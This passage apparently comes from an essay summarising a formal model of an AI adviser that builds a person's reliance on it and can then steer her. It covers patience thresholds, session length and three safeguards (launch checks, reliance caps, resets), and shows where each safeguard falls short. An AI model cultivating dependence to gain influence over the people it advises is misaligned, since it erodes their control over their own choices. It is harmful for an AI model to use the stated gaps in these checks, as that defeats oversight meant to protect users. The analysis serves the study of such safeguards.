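With $c = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and no fading, the threshold is about 0.909. An adviser less patient than this always gives the most helpful answer. A more patient one builds reliance and then stops, because each message adds less as reliance approaches 1. The table shows what happens when the relationship never ends and reliance starts at 0.

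| Discount rate | Rounds spent building reliance | Final reliance | Guaranteed value per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 64 | 47% | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 459 | 99% | 0.01 |

The length of a session has a similar effect. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$ and the adviser loses all its influence at the end of each session. Sending a reliance-building message in the first round loses the adviser 0.1 but adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. In a fifteen-round session, the discounted gain from the other fourteen rounds is $0.01\,(0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{14}) \approx 0.097$, which is less than the loss. A sixteenth round raises the gain to 0.102, so the best policy then includes building reliance.

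The switch is sharp, but its immediate effect is tiny. In the sixteen-round session, only the first such message is worth sending, and reliance reaches just 1%. The example shows that the incentive depends on how long the relationship lasts, and the large losses come from much longer ones.

Oberman then examines three safeguards. The first checks at launch that the person hardly relies on the adviser, and limits how much each message can change. He proves that every later message passes, and that no such check can rule out a nearly total loss if it ignores how long the relationship will last. This result depends partly on how he defines the limit, which equals the current level of reliance and so rises with the adviser's influence. A limit fixed at the launch level would catch the change in his example, but it would be closer to his second safeguard.

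That safeguard is a cap on reliance that the conversation can't raise. In the two-task example, a 10% cap guarantees the person 0.9 per round. The cap doesn't undo steering that has already happened. If the adviser can move her into a bad state that she can never leave, 10% reliance gives it an 88% chance of doing so within 20 rounds.

The third option is to reset reliance to zero regularly. In the numerical example, resetting every fifteen rounds or fewer removes the incentive to build reliance. But a reset doesn't limit how much influence the adviser can gain within a session, and much of that influence remains if people come back still trusting the adviser. Caps and resets also reduce the influence of good advice.

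An adviser that always recommends the hard task does the person no harm, since she gets 1 in every round however much she relies on it. But her guaranteed value is still $1-\varepsilon$, because she couldn't resist if the advice turned bad. This is the same situation as the kind master's. Oberman describes his worst case as a quantitative version of Pettit's concern with arbitrary power.

It is stricter than most republicans would want, though. It takes the minimum over every possible adviser, so no kind of adviser can be ignored. Ingham and Lovett reject that standard for people because it would make almost everyone unfree. The standard is easier to defend for a new AI system, since people have less basis for deciding which of its possible aims they can ignore. The reliance rate also prevents a total loss of power in the worst case, just as the minimum level of her soldier's obedience did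 for Fiona.

The model's other strong assumption is that when the person doesn't follow the advice, she acts as if she hadn't read it. A real driver who hears "turn left here" might work out that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can use messages this way can guarantee at least as much value as the person in his model, and exactly as much when reliance is 0 or 1. He leaves open whether her guaranteed value falls steadily in between.
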